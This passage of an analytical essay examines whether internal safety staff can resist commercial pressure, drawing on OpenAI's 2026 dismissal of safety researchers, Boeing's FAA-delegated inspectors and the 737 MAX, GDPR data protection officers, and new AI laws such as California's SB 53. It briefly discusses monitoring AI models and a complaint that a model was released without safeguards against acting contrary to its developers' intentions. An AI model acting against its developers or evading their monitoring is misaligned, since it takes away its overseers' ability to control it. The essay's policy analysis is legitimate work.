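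On September 1 The Information published an article about such a technique in Astra, and OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages to talk to an outside safety researcher, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. A week later the company called them into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

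OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about why they were fired. OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. The researchers deny leaking to The Information. Korbak said the company told him verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and added, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said she heard it was for accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports all of this and notes that OpenAI has not disclosed its specific reasons.

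This evidence cannot settle the matter. An employee can campaign for safety and also break a confidentiality rule, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who annoy it. In a similar case in 2024, OpenAI fired a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

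After their dismissal, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the Safety and Security Committee and two other advisory bodies. Their letter, published as *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, is the most direct appeal to the mission in any of these cases. They say they acted "in line with OpenAI's mission" and urge their former colleagues to keep holding the company to it. They ask OpenAI to let outside auditors work inside the company, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and protect open discussion between its researchers and the rest of the field.

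They base the first request on Altman's public commitment of September 12, 2026 to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and they don't mention the Charter. Altman had made the commitment himself less than a month earlier, and people would be able to see whether he kept it.

A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the recommendations. As Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI would have expressed support whether or not it meant it. He thought a better test would be how OpenAI responded to the letter's request for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. With written rules, an employee could show that she had followed them, rather than having to hope that her manager interprets the mission as she does. The three researchers believed they had been following the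 mission.

### Who cited a charter

OpenAI's Charter hardly appears in the public record of these disputes. The directors who dismissed Altman and the employees who wanted him back both spoke of the mission. Leike complained about priorities and computing power, and Jain referred to test results. The former employees who filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit relied on the Charter by name, but they had already left the company and were trying to persuade a judge.

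The mission seems to have had most influence on who came to work at OpenAI and how they saw their jobs. The three researchers wrote that it had been "central to our lives". People who believe in a mission may look harder for problems and take more risks to report them. But the mission was much less useful to them once a manager disagreed, because the managers claimed to be serving it too. The letter closes with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", which employees had posted widely on social media in November 2023 to get Altman reinstated.

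Staff may often cite the Charter in meetings and private messages. If their managers give way, a launch plan would change without outsiders ever learning about it.

### Refusals that stay private

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the OpenAI committee that can halt a release. In 2025, the Associated Press asked him whether the committee had ever done so. He declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*.

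A company can choose which refusals to publicise. OpenAI made its head of safety systems available to explain the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra while Altman was calling for the whole industry to slow down, and the story supported his argument. It had no similar reason to announce that it had launched a product over its safety team's objections. Murati's account of the skipped safety review became public only because Musk sued and lawyers questioned her under oath.

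Former employees can fill some of the gaps, but until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. At least one researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign. OpenAI released former employees from the restriction after Vox reported on it. Anyone who left quietly before then may have had objections as serious as Leike's.

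Published cases can't show how often safety staff win. They leave out objections that managers overruled without the public finding out, which makes companies look more careful than they are. They also leave out problems that were fixed early, which makes companies look less careful. Researchers who studied the National Environmental Policy Act had the same difficulty, but they could read thousands of public impact statements with other agencies' comments attached, and courts could order an agency to produce its records.

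Outside evaluators could eventually provide something comparable. With access like an employee's, METR's staff might see which warnings a safety team raised before a launch and what managers did about them. How much the public learns will depend on what the companies let the evaluators publish. Anthropic's agreement with METR excludes its model designs from the information employees should share, and METR said that OpenAI had redacted some findings from its pilot review.

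## What happens when a statute binds a private company

Boeing has competitors, investors and delivery dates, much as an AI company does. It also has more than 1,000 employees who inspect aircraft and approve designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator. A federal statute forbids their supervisors to interfere with this work. Their case can show how a statute affects internal safety staff at a company under commercial pressure.

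### Boeing employees who sign for the regulator

Congress has allowed the government to delegate certification work since the 1920s. The FAA's 2024 *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* explains the current system. The FAA authorises a company to act on its behalf, and a group of the company's employees, called the unit, does the work. Boeing has held such an authorisation since 2009.

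A unit member might check a design against FAA standards, witness a test or issue an airworthiness certificate, which is the last thing an aircraft needs before Boeing can deliver it. While doing this work, she represents the FAA, is legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it. Boeing has to give her enough authority and make sure her other duties don't interfere.

A unit member at Boeing who refuses to sign can hold up an aircraft, at least until someone else with the same authority signs. Few other internal safety staff have a power so close to a veto. The dam agency, for example, can still build a dam after its biologist reports that it would badly harm fish. But Boeing still pays the unit member, and she may want a career there after the aircraft has left.

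### The 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators blamed new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down.

After an 18-month investigation by Democratic staff, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blamed Boeing's faulty technical assumptions and lack of transparency, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. The staff also found several cases in which Boeing employees who represented the FAA failed to give it information that could have made the aircraft safer. In one case, according to Business Jet Traveler, a representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but never relayed them to the FAA, and Boeing did not adequately change the design.

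The representative noticed a problem and objected. Although the representative had a channel to the regulator that most internal safety staff lack, the warning stayed inside the company.

Fear may partly explain the silence. In a November 2016 survey of Boeing employees, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it, according to a letter from DeFazio and Larsen, the two congressmen who led the investigation. The survey can't explain any one person's silence, and some representatives may have thought their colleagues would fix the problem.

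A second difficulty was that the regulations themselves may have been inadequate. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with FAA regulations. The committee's staff answered that if a compliant aircraft model could crash twice in five months, the regulations must be defective. If the staff were right, a unit member who faithfully checked the aircraft against the regulations might have had no legal ground for refusing to sign, because her authority was limited to what they required.

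The FAA later alleged that Boeing had also got the structure wrong, with employees in two units reporting to managers who did not hold approved positions in the delegation system between November 2017 and July 2019. It also alleged that managers outside the system put undue pressure on unit members between September 2018 and May 2019, from the month before the first crash to two months after the second. Boeing paid $1.21 million to settle this case and another about pressure during a 787 inspection in 2020, as part of a $6.6 million payment.

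### The ban on interference

Congress responded in 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. One section, which FindLaw reproduces, makes it unlawful for a supervisor at a maker of large passenger aircraft to interfere with a unit member's official work. A supervisor who does so personally faces a civil penalty. Neither NEPA nor the balancing duty of a public benefit corporation has a comparable provision. Under NEPA, a manager who pressures the biologist exposes his agency to a lawsuit but faces no personal fine.

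The definition of interference is narrow, though. It covers "blatant or egregious" behaviour such as harassment or threats, and assigning other duties that conflict with the official ones. A manager who makes no threats but gives a difficult inspector a mediocre review every year would be hard to catch.

A unit member must also report interference to an office inside Boeing. That office investigates and sends the report and its findings to the FAA, so the FAA learns of the pressure from the company that may have applied it. For years the FAA was also slow to act on these reports. By 2024 it had closed only 14 of the 34 allegations Boeing had reported, after an average of 335 days, which is too long to help an inspector under pressure over a delivery that week.

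### What the expert panel found

The same act required the review that produced the 2024 panel report. The panel held more than 250 interviews and read over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. It concluded that Boeing had made interference less likely by moving the unit's management away from the design engineers and business units. But it thought retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and the rankings Boeing uses to decide whom to furlough first.

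Some of the reorganisation changed little in practice. Engineers in the unit said they had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Boeing's yearly audit of each engineer's official work also involved her company supervisor, who had a say in her pay and career. Other unit members said they were reassigned, without having asked, after they raised concerns. None of this would obviously count as "blatant or egregious".

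The FAA also undercut the unit. Its own staff told the panel that FAA managers had, in some cases, reached agreements with Boeing that overruled a unit member and the FAA's oversight team, without consulting either. A unit member can stay independent of her employer only while the regulator backs her, and she loses that backing when the regulator's managers settle the matter with her employer.

Safety played a small part in Boeing's executive pay. Product safety contributed 5 percentage points, or about 4%, of the 116% that executives received under the company performance score for 2022. Long-term awards also required them to complete safety training. The panel noted that the formula might have changed for 2023.

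The panel had no comparison group, and it reviewed Boeing at a bad time. People who have suffered retaliation may also be more likely to agree to talk about it. Still, in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 recommendations, including the nine that applied to itself.

### One inspector and a delivery schedule

In September 2025 the FAA (2025) proposed fining Boeing $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. One of them is nearly the same as the dispute between the safety researcher and her head of product. A Boeing employee outside the unit pressured a unit member to sign off on a 737 MAX so Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had determined the aircraft did not meet the standards. The FAA's announcement does not say whether the member signed.

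This happened three years after Congress banned interference in 2020. The ban may not have covered the person responsible, because it applies to supervisors and the FAA described this person only as an employee. The company received the fine.

The FAA said it had used its maximum authority under the statute in fining Boeing US$3.1 million. But the fine also covered hundreds of quality violations at two factories, including some connected to the panel that blew off an Alaska Airlines flight in January 2024, so the share for pressuring one inspector must have been a fraction of the total. Senator Richard Blumenthal called such fines "easily absorbed as the cost of doing business". Boeing paid in full in January 2026, and nobody disclosed the payment until September, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026).

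He has arithmetic on his side. Boeing's revenue in 2024 was about $66.5 billion, so the fine came to

$3.14 million ÷ $66.5 billion ≈ 0.005%,

or roughly 25 minutes of sales.

The FAA's much stronger sanction is withholding permission. It took over issuing all airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. After the Alaska Airlines accident it also capped production of the 737 MAX at 38 a month, and raised the cap to 47 only by the summer of 2026, as Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*. An executive who could ignore a $3 million penalty has to take the loss of nine aircraft a month seriously. If an inspector warns him that a bad aircraft could bring the cap back down, the warning directly concerns the executive's own production goal.

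### The same inspection under two employers

From September 2025, Boeing's unit and the FAA's own inspectors issued certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks. They worked to the same standards in the same factories and differed mainly in who employed them. After eight months the FAA (2026) reported that the two groups' findings were comparable, and it returned all of the certification work to Boeing on July 20, 2026.

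Boeing's inspectors apparently found at least as many faults as the government's. If commercial pressure had made them lenient, one would expect them to have found fewer. This is unusually direct evidence on whether a statutory duty needs a public employer to work.

I would not lean on the result too heavily.

The FAA published the conclusion without the figures behind it. Boeing's managers knew that the agency was comparing the two groups and could keep control of the certificates if Boeing's group did worse. The trial shows how company inspectors behave while a regulator checks their work every other week, but not how they will behave in 2028.

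### Data protection officers in Europe

The European Union has put a similar duty inside a far wider range of organisations. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires a data protection officer in every public authority except courts acting as courts. It also requires one in any company whose core business involves monitoring people on a large scale, or handling large amounts of sensitive data such as health records. Hospitals, ministries and advertising firms therefore all work under the same three articles:

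- Article 37 covers who must appoint an officer. She needs expert knowledge of data protection law, and the organisation must give her contact details to the regulator.
- Article 38 protects her position. Her employer must involve her early in every data protection issue and give her the resources she needs. It may not instruct her on how to do her tasks, or dismiss or penalise her for doing them. She reports directly to the highest level of management.
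- Article 39 lists the tasks. She advises the organisation, monitors whether it complies, advises on impact assessments and acts as the regulator's contact.

On paper, this solves several problems that privacy officers in US departments had. A new chief executive can't lawfully leave the post vacant, as happened at Homeland Security, or place it several layers below top management. But the company doesn't need the officer's approval to launch a product. Management may hear her advice and launch it anyway, and the company, not the officer, is liable for any breach.

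The GDPR protects a data protection officer only from being dismissed for doing her tasks, and an employer who wants to remove her will usually give another reason. German law is stricter and allows dismissal only for a serious reason. In *Leistritz* (2022), a German company had dismissed its officer in a restructuring that outsourced her work. The EU's Court of Justice accepted the German rule, as long as it doesn't stop a company from removing an officer who is unqualified or fails to do the job properly.

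*X-FAB Dresden* (2023) concerned a data protection officer who also chaired his company's works council, which represents employees. The court held that an officer may not hold a second role in which he decides why and how the organisation processes personal data, because he would be checking his own decisions. National courts must apply this test case by case. Regulators also penalise such conflicts. In 2022, Berlin's data protection authority announced a €525,000 fine against a retail group's subsidiary whose officer also managed companies that processed the data he was meant to oversee.

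Surveys give conflicting pictures of the job. In 2023, 25 European data protection authorities collected more than 17,000 responses from organisations and their data protection officers. Most officers said they received no instructions on how to do their work and that management generally followed their advice, although many lacked resources. A survey of more than 1,000 data protection professionals, published by the campaign group noyb in January 2024, was bleaker. About 74% thought a regulator who walked into an average company would find relevant violations, and respondents described pressure from marketing departments and senior managers to limit compliance.

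Both surveys are slanted. An officer who answers a regulator's questionnaire knows that the regulator can fine her employer, while noyb's main work is filing complaints against companies, so it probably attracts respondents who share its frustration. The answers are also compatible, since a manager can let the officer give her opinion freely, follow it on small matters and ignore it when a lot of money is at stake.

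### Laws that bind AI developers to their own frameworks

AI safety researchers now have statutes to rely on too. These laws mostly leave each company to write its own safety framework, but they attach legal consequences to that framework.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first such law in the United States. It applies most strictly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it tests for catastrophic risks, which thresholds it uses and how it reviews safeguards before it deploys a model. New York's RAISE Act follows SB 53 closely. The EU's AI Act instead requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how a framework can meet that duty.

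| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Framework, plus a report with each new model | Framework | Framework goes to the EU's AI Office; public summaries in some cases |
| Is departing from the framework a violation? | Yes | Yes | Only if it also breaches the act's own duties |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new oversight office | European Commission |
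| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Date of effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

In the earlier example, a researcher's team hasn't finished testing whether a model could help with an attack. Before 2026, she could quote her company's framework to the head of product, and he could reply that it was only a policy. In California, she can now tell him that if the framework promises a completed test before launch, launching without one is illegal.

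SB 53 also protects employees like her who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not retaliate if they tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager that the company has broken the act, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident.

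Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and send the reports to officers and directors every quarter. Neither Anthropic's trust nor OpenAI's safety committee has a published way for employees to send it a memo, so this channel may be the most practical part of the law for internal safety staff. It is too slow to affect a launch two weeks away, but directors who receive a warning through it can't later claim they didn't know.

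### The first complaint

SB 53 faced its first public test within weeks of taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had classified the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that the company's framework required safeguards to keep the model from acting against its developers' intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

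OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read its framework as requiring those safeguards only when a model had both high cyber capability and the ability to work alone for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Fortune reported that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The Midas Project could only complain, because only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, whereas under NEPA a dam's opponent who has standing can sue the agency herself. The dispute was also about what a sentence written by OpenAI meant. Boeing's inspectors rarely face disputes over their company's own wording, because the FAA writes the standards they apply.

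### Do companies promise less?

A law that punishes a company for breaking its promises gives it a reason to make vaguer ones. A lawyer who had followed the Codex dispute would surely advise OpenAI to clear up the ambiguity, and the easiest way is to promise less. For example, the company could replace "We will complete these tests before release" with "We consider a range of evidence before release," which would be hard to violate.

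Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed its promise to pause. The timing fits the worry, but the company cited competition, which would have existed without the law.

In January 2023 the FAA proposed a rule that Congress had called for. It would require manufacturers to adopt a code of ethics stating that safety is their highest priority. That August, Boeing changed its safety policy from "we make safety our top priority" to "safety is our foundation". The expert panel that recorded the change gave no cause for it. A company that expected to be held to the first phrase might well prefer the second, although companies change their slogans for many reasons.

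SB 53 provides some protection against a company weakening its framework. The framework must address each topic on the statute's list, and a company that materially changes it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A researcher who sees a promise removed can then read the official reason and dispute it. The European code leaves less room for weakening, because people outside the company decided what a framework should contain. But none of the three laws requires a company to keep a specific promise in its framework if that promise goes beyond the legal minimum, and specific promises are the ones a researcher can use to argue for delaying a launch.

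### Fines and delays

Whether a head of product listens will depend partly on what a violation costs. SB 53's strictest duties apply only above $500 million of revenue, so the maximum penalty for one violation can never exceed

$1 million ÷ $500 million = 0.2%

of a covered company's annual revenue, and for the largest developers it is far less. New York's legislature originally passed penalties of up to $10 million and $30 million, before the governor negotiated them down.

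Suppose a new model would earn $10 million a day and finishing the tests would take two weeks. Waiting would postpone $140 million of sales, and the maximum Californian penalty equals less than two and a half hours of those sales. A manager who thought only about money would launch, even if he were certain the attorney general would win. In Europe, a company with $20 billion of turnover could face a fine of up to $600 million, which would give the same manager a financial reason to wait if he thought the Commission would impose anything near the maximum.

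A NEPA injunction works differently because its cost grows with the project. The order against Tellico Dam stopped construction for almost two years, and the Tennessee Valley Authority could not have paid to keep building. Payment could not lift the FAA's production cap either. California's attorney general has no comparable power under SB 53 to hold back a model until the company finishes its tests, but the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one.

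Besides leading to fines, a finding that a company broke its own safety rules could frighten customers, support other lawsuits and embarrass the company before a stock market listing. Companies that handle personal data seem to worry about these consequences, and they also face GDPR fines of up to 2% of turnover for mistreating a data protection officer. But Boeing had all of those reasons to comply after 346 deaths, and someone there still pressured an inspector to get an aircraft out on time.
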